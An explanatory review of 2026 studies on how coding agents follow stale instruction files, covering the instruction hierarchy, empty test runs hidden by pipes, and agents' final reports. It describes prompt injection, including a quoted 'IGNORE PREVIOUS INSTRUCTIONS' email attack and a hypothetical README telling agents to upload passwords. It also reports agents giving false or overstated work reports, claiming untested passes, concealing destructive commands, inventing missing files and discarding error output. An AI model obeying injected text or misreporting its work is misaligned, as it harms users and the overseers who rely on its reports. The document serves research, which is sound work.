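Alternatively, Claude Code may prefer one form, such as whole cents, and use it regardless of the conventions in the file and the code. Xu and Wu reversed the roles in about half of the projects, so such a preference would make its choices match the file close to 50% of the time. A share slightly below half would also fit this explanation. Deciding between the two explanations would require separate results for projects where the file specified a given form and projects where the code used it.

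Money was not an exception in the STYLE.md experiment. Agents used floating-point fractions for money whenever the document required it, although the existing code used whole cents. Each task asked for a new handler with its own arithmetic, so the new code may have had less need to exchange amounts with the old. The experiments also used different models and kinds of document. It would be unwise to rely on an agent to notice an outdated rule just because the rule concerns something important.

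### How far the results apply

Mohammadi and colleagues specified four predictions in advance and added the comparison between document and code later, though they treat it as one of their main results. Researchers who choose what to analyse after seeing some data are more likely to pick out a chance pattern. However, chance is an unlikely explanation for 39 trials out of 39, and Xu and Wu's results also support the finding.

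Xu and Wu have no condition without an instruction file, so we can't tell from their figures alone how often the agents would have matched the code without a contradictory rule. Zhu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol with and without such a rule. Existing endpoints followed one convention, and the rule, in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, asked for the other. The number of runs that adopted the other convention rose from 0 of 60 without the rule to all 60 with it. In four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript, the rule raised the number of successful runs from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

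This is strong evidence that a line in an instruction file can change what agents write. However, the existing code in these tests also matched the agents' defaults, so the zeros don't show that the agents were copying the code. The rule also explicitly took precedence over existing code, unlike an ordinary line such as "Use print() for progress messages". And it reflected a new decision by the user, so the agents that obeyed it were right to do so.

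In Xu and Wu's projects, by contrast, the file was always the outdated source, so following the code was always correct. The 91.4% therefore measures how well agents obey the precedence sentence. It doesn't measure how often the sentence leads to the right choice in projects where the code may be wrong, for example because a contributor broke a sound rule.

The existing code in the 40 projects was also entirely consistent, whereas a real team may be halfway through changing conventions. Zhu and colleagues tested mixed code without an explicit rule about which convention to use. Agents adopted the less usual convention in 21% of runs when one of three closely related files used it, 49% when two did, and 96% when all three did. If half of the warehouse modules use `print()` and the other half use `logging`, an instruction to follow the existing code doesn't determine which one to use, and the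 agent's choice may depend on which files it reads.

Agents may also follow instruction files less consistently in real projects. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the near-uniform obedience in both experiments with its own results for three stale lines from real repositories. These lines contained outdated paths rather than conventions, and the share of runs in which agents acted on them ranged from nearly all to none.

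In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) wrote scripts to check whether 6,541 agent commits in 268 repositories complied with individual instructions in the projects' files. The agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never. The researchers didn't test whether the instructions were up to date. Some of the instructions that agents ignored may have been stale, in which case ignoring them would have been better for the code.

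## Why a written instruction outranks the code

Xu and Wu explain the agents' preference for the stale file with three premises: the line in the instruction file is worded as a command, the harness delivers it as an instruction while the code arrives as tool output, and training teaches models to rank instructions above tool output. If all three hold, an agent can be expected to follow a stale line even when it has read the code and noticed the conflict.

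Neither Xu and Wu nor Mohammadi and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time, so other explanations may fit the same results.

### Wording and delivery

Xu and Wu treat "Use print() for progress messages" as a description of the old code worded as a command. If the line read "All modules use print()", the agent would at least have a reason to compare it with the modules, but as written it is just an instruction to follow.

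Claude Code's remark that four existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md" fits this premise, since it treats the file as a standard the modules failed to meet. But Xu and Wu didn't repeat their runs with the same lines reworded as descriptions, so we don't know how much the wording matters.

The premise about delivery is easier to confirm, because anyone can inspect what the harness sends to the model. Codex CLI adds no preamble about exact compliance, and Xu and Wu conclude from its results that the effect doesn't depend on emphatic wording. Their conclusion is convincing for GPT-6 Sol, but Claude Code's preamble may still influence Claude, since they never ran Claude Code without it.

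### The instruction hierarchy

The third premise rests on *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues. It describes an email assistant that opens a message containing the words "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS" and an order to forward the user's whole inbox to an outside address, and the assistant obeys. This is a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the model will read.

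The attack can succeed because a model receives everything as text. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the common diagnosis is that language models have no mechanism for distinguishing instructions from data. Wallace and colleagues compare this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. To address it, they trained the model to prioritize system messages first, then user messages, then tool output.

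"The Instruction Hierarchy" sorts lower-ranked instructions into two groups. An aligned instruction fits what the higher-ranked messages ask for, as when a user asks a car salesman bot to speak Spanish. A misaligned instruction opposes the higher-ranked messages or has nothing to do with them.

For aligned instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to answer as if it had received the complete request. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed otherwise.

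They trained a second model to produce planted instructions for web search results and rewarded it for confusing the first. For simplicity, they assumed that any instruction found while browsing or using a tool is misaligned.

After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks much better, including kinds that were not in the training data. It also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

Coding agents need this protection because they read a lot of text that their users didn't write. Suppose the warehouse project depends on an outside package, and someone has added a line to the package's README telling coding agents to upload the project's passwords. An agent that can run shell commands could upload them. If the model has learned the ordering well, it will treat the line as part of the document and keep working on the low-stock warning.

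### How OpenAI ranks messages now

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave, and OpenAI says it trains them to align with the document. The *Model Spec* instructs models to follow a chain of command, in which each instruction has an authority level. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers (here, the people who build an application on the model) and from users. Xu and Wu cite the *Model Spec* as giving tool output no authority of its own.

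Codex CLI places an AGENTS.md file in a user message, so by message type the file ranks with whatever the user types, even though the user may not have written or read it. A code file from the same repository, perhaps by the same author, arrives as tool output and ranks last.

OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. A stale description is arguably a false premise, but the summary doesn't mention instruction files.

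A newer training set makes the ordering more precise. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool output. Their rule starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and goes through the roles from the highest to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from role i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

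In words, the model follows a role's instructions if it can do so without violating anything ranked higher. Otherwise it ignores the conflicting ones.

Each training task contains a high-priority instruction, such as "Output must be valid JSON", and an empty slot for a lower-priority message. A separate attacker model fills the slot by proposing a message, testing it on the model in training, and revising it based on the result until it stops or runs out of attempts. A short Python program then checks whether each response obeys the high-priority instruction, and reinforcement learning rewards the responses that do. To keep the model from scoring well by refusing too much, some tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, and refusing it counts as a failure.

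Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on an internal set of prompt injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. The model also did slightly worse in general chat, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

These results show that developers can strengthen the ordering. Xu and Wu make the stronger claim that the dataset strengthens it in current models. For GPT-6 Sol, this is an inference, because Guo and colleagues report results for GPT-5-Mini.

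There is less evidence about Anthropic's models. OpenAI tested Claude 4 models and found that they handled conflicts between system and user messages slightly better than its own o3. The Claude 4 models are older than Claude Sonnet 5.5, and these conflicts don't involve tool output.

### Existing code gives no orders

The hierarchy ranks instructions, and an existing call to `logger.info` isn't one. It shows what the program does.

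Wallace and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won their basketball game. The search returns one result with a planted instruction to email the conversation to an attacker and another with the score. In the ideal reply, the model ignores the planted instruction and reports the score. Both results are tool output, so the low rank of tool output doesn't mean the model should disregard the information in it.

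Under the rule from IH-Challenge, the system message in the warehouse project leaves many possible responses. The user message, which contains both CLAUDE.md and the task request, narrows them to those that add a low-stock warning with `print()`. The agent then opens `inventory.py`, but the code contains no instructions, so it excludes no responses and the agent still uses `print()`.

If tool output ranked first instead of last, the code would still rule nothing out, and the agent would still use `print()`. On this reading, the agent follows the stale line because it is the only instruction about progress messages, and the low rank of tool output has no effect.

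The ranking matters only if the model interprets the existing calls as an implied instruction to use `logging`. The two instructions then conflict, and the model follows the one in the user message because it ranks higher. Xu and Wu make a similar argument when they write that the ordering also decides conflicts between an instruction and the code.

Training on instructions might also teach a model to give less weight to anything a tool returns, since the gains that Guo and colleagues measured extended to tests unlike the training tasks. But the training sets don't cover that case. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reviews several of them, and they all set one instruction against another. Its own method does the same, with pairs of text-processing instructions.

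Researchers could test the third premise by taking a model that hasn't had this training, running it on Xu and Wu's 40 projects, then training it on IH-Challenge and running it again. OpenAI has released the dataset, so they could do this with an open-weight model. If the training is responsible, the model should follow the stale file more often afterwards. They would need a model that often follows the code before the training, because one that already follows the file in 90% of its choices couldn't show much of an increase.

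Claude Code's choices about money and configuration are also hard to explain by message type alone. In most of them, the agent did not follow the stale file, even though the file and the code reached it in the usual way, so something about the content must have affected the outcome.

### What the precedence sentence can establish

Xu and Wu derived two predictions from their explanation. Agents should follow the stale file even after detecting the conflict, and adding a sentence that gives the code precedence should reverse the outcome. Claude Code's behavior clearly confirmed the first prediction, since it reported the conflict in nearly every run but mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rarely reported a conflict, so its replies don't show whether it detected one. In the 20 runs where it rewrote old modules, though, it must at least have detected that their style differed from what the file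 prescribed.

The reversal was large for both agents. Once instructed to copy the code's conventions, they did so in nine choices out of ten, which shows that they can recognise those conventions.

However, a model that obeys instructions but has never learned to rank tool output would behave the same way. It would follow the instruction about progress messages when the sentence about disagreements between documentation and code was absent, and follow that sentence when it was present. The result therefore supports the idea that agents treat the file as something to obey, but it doesn't show that the rank of tool output is the reason.

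The hierarchy can't explain why the sentence took precedence over the `print()` line either. Both harnesses put the user-level and project-level files in the same message, so the two have equal rank. Guo and colleagues used a second model to monitor responses, and their example prompt for it includes the rule that a later instruction supersedes an earlier one of equal rank. The user-level file comes first, so the `print()` line should have taken precedence under that rule.

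Xu and Wu answer that the sentence addresses this exact case. That may be right, but it depends on what counts as specific. The `print()` line is more specific about progress messages, and the sentence about what to do when sources disagree. Perhaps the agents took the sentence as guidance on how to read the rest of the file rather than as a competing instruction. Either way, they considered what the instructions meant as well as where they appeared.

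### A standard that arrived as tool output

The STYLE.md experiment is harder to explain by message type. The agents apparently read the document through a tool, as they did the old modules, so both sources would have had the lowest rank. The agents still followed the document.

The instruction to reread STYLE.md may have given the document extra authority, because an agent told to reread a standard before writing code will reasonably assume it should apply that standard.

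The instruction hierarchy allows a model to follow instructions it finds in a file if they align with the user's request. Wallace and colleagues count "Click here for the Philadelphia 76ers score" on a website as an aligned instruction if the user wants to know the score, although their training data treated all instructions in tool output as misaligned. Similarly, the rules in STYLE.md would be aligned with a task that refers to the file.

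But a script released the tasks, so each one probably reached the agent as tool output too, rather than as an ordinary user message. Presumably the user's opening prompt was to work through the tasks, the tasks included an instruction to reread STYLE.md, and STYLE.md contained the rules. If so, the document's authority came from the user's original request through two layers of tool output. The model couldn't have determined this from the message type, so it must have worked out what the user wanted.

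Mohammadi and colleagues left open whether a written instruction outranks the code because of its authority, its form or the order in which the agent reads the two. Xu and Wu offer their results as an answer, but the file and the code in their experiment also differ in all three respects.

### Rules are easier to act on than examples

A rival explanation is that a written instruction is less ambiguous than code. Code shows a convention only by example, and the same examples can fit several rules. If `inventory.py` reports deliveries with `logger.info`, the team may want `logging` for all messages, or only for stock movements, or the author may just have liked it. The agent has to decide whether to use `logging` for a low-stock warning. The instruction "Use print() for progress messages" leaves the agent much less to interpret.

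The STYLE.md results fit this explanation well. Without a standard, the agents wrote the better form in only 33% of decisions, although the code used it consistently. No instruction contradicted the code, so a ranking of conflicting instructions can't account for the poor result. The agents either failed to infer the conventions or didn't think they had to follow them.

Xu and Wu's results help to separate those two possibilities, at least for their own projects. Claude Code described the conflicts without being asked, so it had recognised the conventions in the code, but it had no reason to treat them as binding. An example shows what someone did, while a rule makes clear whether the next programmer is supposed to do the same.

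This version of the rival explanation also accounts for the precedence sentence, which turns the existing examples into something the agent has been told to follow. It explains why Zhu and colleagues' agents copied the existing endpoints so faithfully, since their prompt asked for the conventions of the existing code. It also doesn't require special training against prompt injection.

The stale lines about money and configuration were presumably as explicit as the others, but Claude Code followed them less often. So explicit wording can't be the only influence either.

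The two explanations are compatible, since a model could prefer explicit rules and also give more weight to those in user messages. The evidence for a preference for explicit rules is currently somewhat better, because that preference can explain the STYLE.md experiment without assumptions about how the user's authority passed to the document.

### Reading order

Reading order could also matter. In both harnesses, the agent reads the instruction file before any code and the precedence sentence before the project-level file. A model that favours whatever it reads first would therefore produce both of Xu and Wu's main results.

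Other experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues show that distance, at least, makes little difference. They gave agents a fact and varied how much irrelevant text separated it from the instruction that used it. The agents solved every task even with 128,000 characters in between. In another test, sixteen engineering rules appeared once in a workspace document, and the agents then worked through up to 96 unrelated tasks. They followed every rule throughout and never reread the document.

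So an early instruction doesn't fade as the session continues, and a rule can remain effective after a single reading. But neither test included a second source that contradicted the first, so order could still act as a tie-breaker. It is also unclear how order would explain the STYLE.md trials, since agents that followed the task instructions would have read the document repeatedly, before and after seeing the old modules.

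### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether message type or explicit wording determines what the agent does by keeping a line's text constant and changing how it reaches the agent. "Use print() for progress messages" could appear in a user message, in a document the agent happens to open, or as a comment in a module, with existing code that uses `logging` each time. In the fourth row of the table, the example is in the user message and the rule is in tool output, which reverses the usual arrangement. That project would have no other code that reports progress.

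| What the agent receives | If message type decides | If explicit wording decides |
|---|---|---|
| The `print()` line in a user message, and code that uses `logging` | `print()` | `print()` |
| The `print()` line in a document the agent opens, and code that uses `logging` | No consistent winner | `print()` |
| The `print()` line as a comment in a module, and code that uses `logging` | No consistent winner | `print()` |
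| Sample code with `print()` in a user message, and the line "Use logging for progress messages" in a document the agent opens | `print()` | `logging` |

The task must not mention the document, or the agent may follow the document because the user pointed to it. Researchers would also have to swap the two conventions in half of the projects, as Xu and Wu did, and vary which source the agent reads first. Repeating each condition with "The project uses print() for progress messages" would test whether phrasing the line as a command matters.

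The reason a written instruction outranks the code would affect where teams keep descriptions of their code. If the reason is message type, moving these descriptions from CLAUDE.md to a document that the agent opens when needed would make them less likely to override the code once they go stale. If the reason is explicit wording, moving them would achieve little, and an old comment or README could mislead an agent as easily as an instruction file.

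## Stale commands and paths that fail without notice

Unlike a stale convention, which a reviewer can find in the code, a stale command or path often leaves no trace there. For example, an agent may run a test command for a folder that no longer exists, find where the tests moved, fix the bug, and deliver the same change it would have made with a correct instruction file.

Silent harm is damage or waste that doesn't show up in the tests or the agent's final report. It takes four forms, and one stale line can cause several.

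| Form | Example | Why the tests don't reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse code that passes the tests | An old rule leads the agent to store money as floating-point numbers | No test uses an amount that exposes the rounding error |
| A check that checks nothing | The test command names a missing folder | No test runs, so none can fail |
| Extra work in every session | The agent has to find the same moved folder again | The finished code is the same |
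| A conflict the user never hears of | The agent works around a wrong line and doesn't mention it | The tests cover the code, not the instruction file |

Whether the user notices the harm can depend on the agent's final report. Of the two agents Xu and Wu tested, Claude Code nearly always told the user about the conflict. Codex CLI almost never did, even though its rewrites of working code usually broke the original tests.

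Software has long had checks that don't test anything. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a release test that checked whether a program's output was a subset of an expected set. When the program crashed, it printed nothing, and the test passed because the empty set is a subset of every set. In another project setup, a type checker never ran because an earlier step always failed and ended the job. Those checks were themselves faulty, but a stale instruction can produce the same result with a working test suite by sending the agent to the wrong folder.

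### Three stale lines from real projects

Mehtiyev and colleagues took three stale lines from active open-source repositories and measured how each affected ordinary bug fixing.

The first project, pyflow, is a framework for analysing Python code without running it. Its instruction file gives a command beginning `pytest tests/ifds` for running one group of tests (pytest finds and runs Python tests). On 14 July 2026 the developers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds`, but the command still uses the old path.

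In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the instruction files still list `base_predictor.py` as the location of an interface that has moved to another file. In aghub, a Rust project, CLAUDE.md explains how to add support for another agent. One step puts the code in a folder that the developers have since moved to a separate package. A second instruction file already gives the new location.

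After the code moved, the maintainers edited the instruction file twice in pyflow, 13 times in cog and four times in aghub, but left the stale line in place every time.

The researchers prepared 22 bugs, eight each in pyflow and aghub and six in cog. The projects' own tests caught all of them. Half of the bug reports named the broken function, and the other half described only the general area, as in "some agent descriptor behavior is wrong". (Descriptors are the part of aghub's code that the stale procedure covers.)

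Agents worked on each bug with the line left stale, corrected to the current path, or removed, and nothing else changed. Comparing the stale and corrected versions isolates the effect of the wrong path, and the runs without the line show whether agents needed it.

Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each attempted every task in Claude Code. Each model made five attempts per version in pyflow and aghub and seven in cog, for 732 runs in total. The prompt contained only the bug report, and Claude Code loaded the instruction file as it usually does. A bug counted as fixed if the relevant tests and the rest of the suite passed on a copy of the agent's final files, with the original tests restored.

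### Why the task decides whether the line matters

The table gives the number of runs in which the agent ran, read or wrote something at the stale path.

| Stale line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command in pyflow | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Code location in cog | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure in aghub | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

For each model, the difference between stale and corrected lines is far too large to be due to chance. The differences between the three projects come mainly from what the tasks required.

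Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, and the file supplied a command for this. Sonnet copied the whole command in 35 of its 40 runs.

No cog task required the file that the stale line named. Bug reports that named the broken function also named its file. When the report was vague, the agent listed the package's files or ran the tests, which pointed to the faulty file. Either way, the agent had the right file within two calls. The stale line was in the context throughout, in the same kind of user message as the other two, and had no visible effect. So an instruction's place in the context is not enough to make an agent act on it.

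In aghub, whether the models looked in the stale folder depended on how specific the bug report was. When the report mentioned agent descriptors without saying where they were, the instruction file appeared to give their location, and Haiku looked in the stale folder in all 20 runs and Sonnet in 19 of 20. When the report named the function, Haiku usually searched for the name, and it used the stale folder in only 4 of 20 runs.

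Sonnet still searched the stale folder in 12 of 20 such runs, although the bug report named the function's current module. It may have done so because it could search the folder listed in the instruction file immediately, but had to work out where the named module was. Mehtiyev and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the 20 runs cover only four bugs.

The agents rarely said where they had found the path. In the 133 runs that used a stale path, they cited the instruction file before using the path in only two, and they never opened the file because the harness had already loaded it. A developer reading the transcript will see a call to a missing folder, but probably won't see that an instruction file prompted it.

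### A test run that runs no tests

A command-line program returns a number called an exit code when it finishes. Zero means success, and other numbers indicate a problem. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, pytest returns 0 if it found tests and they all passed, 1 if some failed, 4 if the command was used incorrectly, and 5 if it found no tests. A command that names a missing folder should therefore count as a failure.

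The pyflow run below combines the steps Mehtiyev and colleagues report for Sonnet when the bug report named the broken function. The commands are simplified.

1. The agent opens the source file and finds the bug.
2. It edits the function.
3. To check the fix, it runs `pytest tests/ifds | tail -n 20`. The vertical bar, called a pipe, passes pytest's output to `tail`, which prints only the last 20 lines. Pytest can't find the folder, runs no tests and exits with an error. `tail` has no trouble printing the few lines it receives and exits with 0. The shell reports 0 for the whole command, so Claude Code returns the result to the model as a successful call.
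4. The text of the result still mentions that the folder is missing. The agent searches the repository and finds `tests/analysis/ifds`.
5. It runs the tests there, and they pass.

The error disappears in the third call because the pipeline ends in `tail`. According to GNU's *Pipelines*, Bash returns the exit code of the last command in a pipeline unless the user has turned on the `pipefail` option, so pytest's exit code is lost.

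Agents have a sensible reason to use `tail`, since a long test log fills the context with text they don't need. *Using Claude Code, May 2026* (okuvshynov, 2026) describes the agent doing this with long-running commands whose important output was expected at the end. If something interesting happened near the beginning, someone had to run the command again. This is one developer's experience, but every agent that ran the documented command in the pyflow runs also shortened its output with `tail` or `head`.

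In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the stale line, at least one call at the old path ran no tests. Claude Code marked none of these calls as an error. In all 40 Sonnet runs, the output of the first such call still contained the message about the missing folder, so the model could discover the problem. In 16 of the 38 Haiku runs that used the stale path, the model added `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages, including this one.

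Sonnet's first check of its fix ran no tests in 19 of 40 runs with the stale command, compared with none of the 40 with the corrected command. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet ran the documented command before editing anything, to reproduce the bug. When the report named the function, it usually went straight to the code and first used the command to check its fix. Haiku explored the project first with either kind of report, and came across the command before editing in 34 of 38 runs.

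A missing folder doesn't always fail this quietly. In aghub, Claude Code flagged the error in 20 of 24 Haiku runs and 13 of 31 Sonnet runs that used the stale folder. Even with the same line in the instruction file, whether the harness flags the error depends partly on the command the agent uses.

The empty check at the stale path usually only delayed testing. Sonnet later ran tests at another path in all 40 of its pyflow runs, and Haiku did so in 36 of 38. An empty check would do more damage if the fix were wrong and the agent accepted the apparent success.

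In harder work, agents' fixes are often wrong even when their own tests pass. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, found that when the agent's own final test passed, the stage also passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, or 24.5% if the previous stage had failed. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents skipped a relevant check or tested a substitute, such as an internal helper function, in 75.3% of unsuccessful runs. Neither benchmark is about stale instructions, but they suggest that even a real test run gives limited assurance, and an agent that mistakes an empty run for a pass has no evidence that its fix works.

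### The cost of two extra calls

Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run with the stale test command than with the corrected one, an increase of roughly a third. The figures in the table are per-task medians averaged over the eight pyflow tasks.

| Model and measure | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, tool calls | 7.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Sonnet, tokens | 195,000 | 152,000 | 222,000 |
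| Haiku, tool calls | 16.0 | 18.2 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, tokens | 536,000 | 648,000 | 454,000 |

The estimate for Sonnet's calls is exploratory, meaning the researchers used it to look for patterns rather than test a prediction. Sonnet's median number of calls was higher with the stale command in seven of the eight tasks, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The interval includes zero after a correction for the number of comparisons, which is needed because making more comparisons raises the likelihood of a chance result. The difference in Sonnet's tokens is not statistically significant.

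Haiku used fewer calls with the stale command than with the corrected one, but its runs varied too much to show that a wrong command helps. On individual tasks, the difference ranged from 18 fewer calls to nine more. An increase of two calls, or a small decrease, could easily go undetected in such data.

The aghub results are consistent with the idea that agents make extra calls only when they depend on the stale line. After a vague bug report, the stale procedure added 2.25 calls per task for Haiku and 2.0 for Sonnet. After a report that named the function, it added none for Haiku and 0.25 for Sonnet, even though Sonnet still entered the stale folder in most of those runs. These figures are also exploratory.

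For a rough comparison, Gloaguen and colleagues found that adding an entire generated instruction file increased the number of steps per task by an average of 2.45 on one benchmark and 3.92 on the other. The models and tasks differ, but two extra calls is a noticeable increase for one wrong line.

The total also depends on how often agents need the line. If a team runs n sessions, a share p of them lead the agent to the stale line, and each encounter costs c extra calls, then the team pays for

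extra calls = n · p · c

If every session needs the test command and a stale version adds two calls each time, 200 sessions a month produce 400 extra calls. A stale location that no task requires adds almost no calls. Mehtiyev and colleagues measured the extra work caused by encountering a stale line, but not how often agents encounter one in everyday work, so nobody yet knows the real total.

Success rates don't reflect this problem. The agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, with no meaningful difference between the three versions of the line. In four of the pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced identical patches, so comparing the code would not show which runs had the stale command.

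Benchmarks that score only the final code have the same blind spot. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, argue that a pass or fail can't explain why a successful run took extra steps or time. They built a tool that searches the agent's actions for patterns such as repeated searches and skipped checks. *AgentLens* (2026) classified 10.7% of successful runs on 47 tasks as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent reached a correct result through a poor process. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. A tool of this kind still has to check whether a test command ran any tests, or it will count the stale pyflow command as a proper check.

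### Agents recover but leave the line in place

Agents used a stale path in 133 runs and recovered in 130 of them. Mehtiyev and colleagues counted a pyflow run as a recovery if the agent later ran tests somewhere else, and an aghub run as a recovery if the agent worked in the current folder.

| Project and model | Runs that used the stale path | Recovered | Named the stale line's error in the final report |
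|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow, Haiku | 38 | 36 | 3 |
| pyflow, Sonnet | 40 | 40 | 17 |
| aghub, Haiku | 24 | 23 | 1 |
| aghub, Sonnet | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Total | 133 | 130 | 21 |

In 98 of the recoveries, the agent searched the repository before reaching the right location. The median recovery took two calls. But agents identified the outdated path or layout in only 21 final reports, and proposed correcting the line in none of them. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs.

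Leaving the file alone is defensible, since the user asked for a bug fix and might not want an agent to change the team's instructions. In 22 of its 120 aghub runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of CLAUDE.md, often adding that it had left them because they were unrelated to the bug. Not mentioning the problem is harder to defend, because a sentence in the final report would have let the user decide whether to fix it.

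Whether Sonnet reported the problem varied with when it ran into the stale command. It mentioned the missing test folder in 17 of the 20 runs where the bug report named the function, but in none of the 20 where the bug report was vague. It usually ran into the command near the end of the run in the first group and near the beginning in the second. Perhaps the agent leaves out problems it solved many calls earlier. However, each bug had only one kind of bug report, so differences between the bugs could also explain the result.

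Xu and Wu ran the same model in the same harness, and it nearly always mentioned the conflict in its replies. In their projects, though, the conflict remained in the finished code, because the new feature used one convention and the old modules another. In pyflow, the agent had already found the tests, and nothing in its patch remained inconsistent. An agent may be more likely to report a conflict that affects the result than a problem it has already worked around. Users would then hear least about the stale lines that agents work around most successfully.

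### What a user can learn from the final report

The agent's final report is often the only account of its work that a developer reads. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the records of what the agents had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

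One of their cases resembles the pyflow run. An agent ran Biome, a code checker, but filtered its output to show only lines containing "Checked". That left one line, a count of 236 files checked with no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean". The filtered output showed only that Biome had run, not whether the code had passed, and a later check found a formatting error.

This kind of error was a fairly small part of the problem. Of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 21 misreported the outcome of a check and 235 overstated what the agent had accomplished. In every case a user had objected and the agent had admitted the mistake, so the proportions may not hold for errors that nobody noticed.

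Outright false claims about testing seem less common in small trials. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' final messages with their command logs to find runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, concealed a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two. Most of the 14 configurations never did. Eighteen runs per configuration are too few to measure rare behavior precisely.

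An agent can report its results accurately and still not tell the user about a stale line. In pyflow, for example, the agent might try the wrong command first, then run the right tests and truthfully report that they pass without mentioning the first attempt. Yang and colleagues' rate of unfaithful reports therefore doesn't measure how often agents leave stale lines unmentioned.

### When there is nothing left to find

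The agents recovered so often partly because the tests and code still existed in a new location. Mohammadi and colleagues studied a harder situation by withholding facts that the agents needed and could not find elsewhere. Agents reported that they were blocked in 17 of the 46 trials where all the required facts were missing. Claude Opus did so in all eight of its trials, Claude Sonnet in two of eight, and GPT-5 in Codex CLI in none of eight.

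Agents that did not stop often guessed a value, and some created the missing file. The tests in that experiment caught the errors because they checked the exact values. In a project with weaker tests, a reference to a deleted configuration file could lead an agent to invent the file's contents without anyone noticing. No experiment has tested whether a stale line in an instruction file causes this.

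### Correcting the line compared with removing it

Only correcting the path prevented every visit to the old location. Removing the line was nearly as effective in pyflow, where one of 80 runs still used the old path, but less so in aghub, where 20 of 80 did. All 20 of those runs began with a vague bug report. Their instruction files didn't mention the old folder, so the agents must have guessed from the structure of the code that descriptors belonged there.

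Removing the test command didn't save Sonnet any calls either. It needed 7.8 per run, the same as with the stale command, because it had to find the tests itself. The corrected command saved that work. Compared with having no command, the stale one also added the risk of an empty check.

As in the STYLE.md experiment, deleting a wrong line limits the damage but also discards information that a correct line would have provided.

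That advantage depends on whether agents need the information. In cog, where no task required the file that the stale line named, correcting or removing the line made no detectable difference. Mehtiyev and colleagues didn't measure how much work either repair takes. Finding a folder's new location is easy when the version history records the move, but it may take longer if developers have split the folder's contents between several places.

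### The conditions for silent harm

The 732 runs test only three stale lines. Each line came from a different project with its own tasks, so the effect of the kind of line can't be separated from the effect of the project. The agents fixed mostly small bugs that the researchers had planted, and both models came from Anthropic and ran in Claude Code. The pyflow figures therefore don't establish how often agents in general obey stale test commands. The shell mechanism is more general, because a pipe can hide an exit code regardless of which model wrote the command.

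Within those limits, the first condition for silent harm is that the task leads the agent to the command or file the stale line names. With a test command, this happens in almost any session that changes code. With a file location, it happens only when the agent has to find that file and has no better clue, although Sonnet's behavior in aghub shows that a better clue doesn't always help.

The second condition is that the agent can still finish despite the problem. It can hide the failure with `tail`, find the new folder with a search, or follow an old convention that still produces working code. An error that the harness shows the agent doesn't necessarily reach the user. In aghub, Claude Code flagged the missing folder in 33 of 55 runs, but only one final report mentioned the outdated layout.

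The user doesn't learn about a stale command or path if the tests pass and the final report omits the problem. Suppose the warehouse project's team has moved its stock tests to a new folder, but CLAUDE.md still names the old one. Claude Code adds the low-stock warning and runs the test command from CLAUDE.md, which finds no tests. It then finds the new folder and runs the tests there. It reports, correctly, that the feature works and all tests pass. The user accepts the change, and the next session starts with the same wrong command.

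## When instruction files contradict each other

A team that corrects a stale line in one instruction file can easily leave the old version in another. In aghub, for example, only one of two instruction files gave the current location of the moved folder. Files can also disagree when none of them is stale, because different people write them. A developer's user-level file records personal habits, while the project-level file records what the team agreed on, and their authors may never have compared the two files.

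What the agent does about the contradiction depends first of all on whether both lines reach the model.

### Replacement and concatenation

A harness that finds several instruction files can use either replacement or concatenation. With replacement, it picks one file by a fixed rule, such as choosing the file closest to the code the agent is editing, and leaves the others out of the context. With concatenation, it joins all the files into one text, and the model has to resolve any contradictions.

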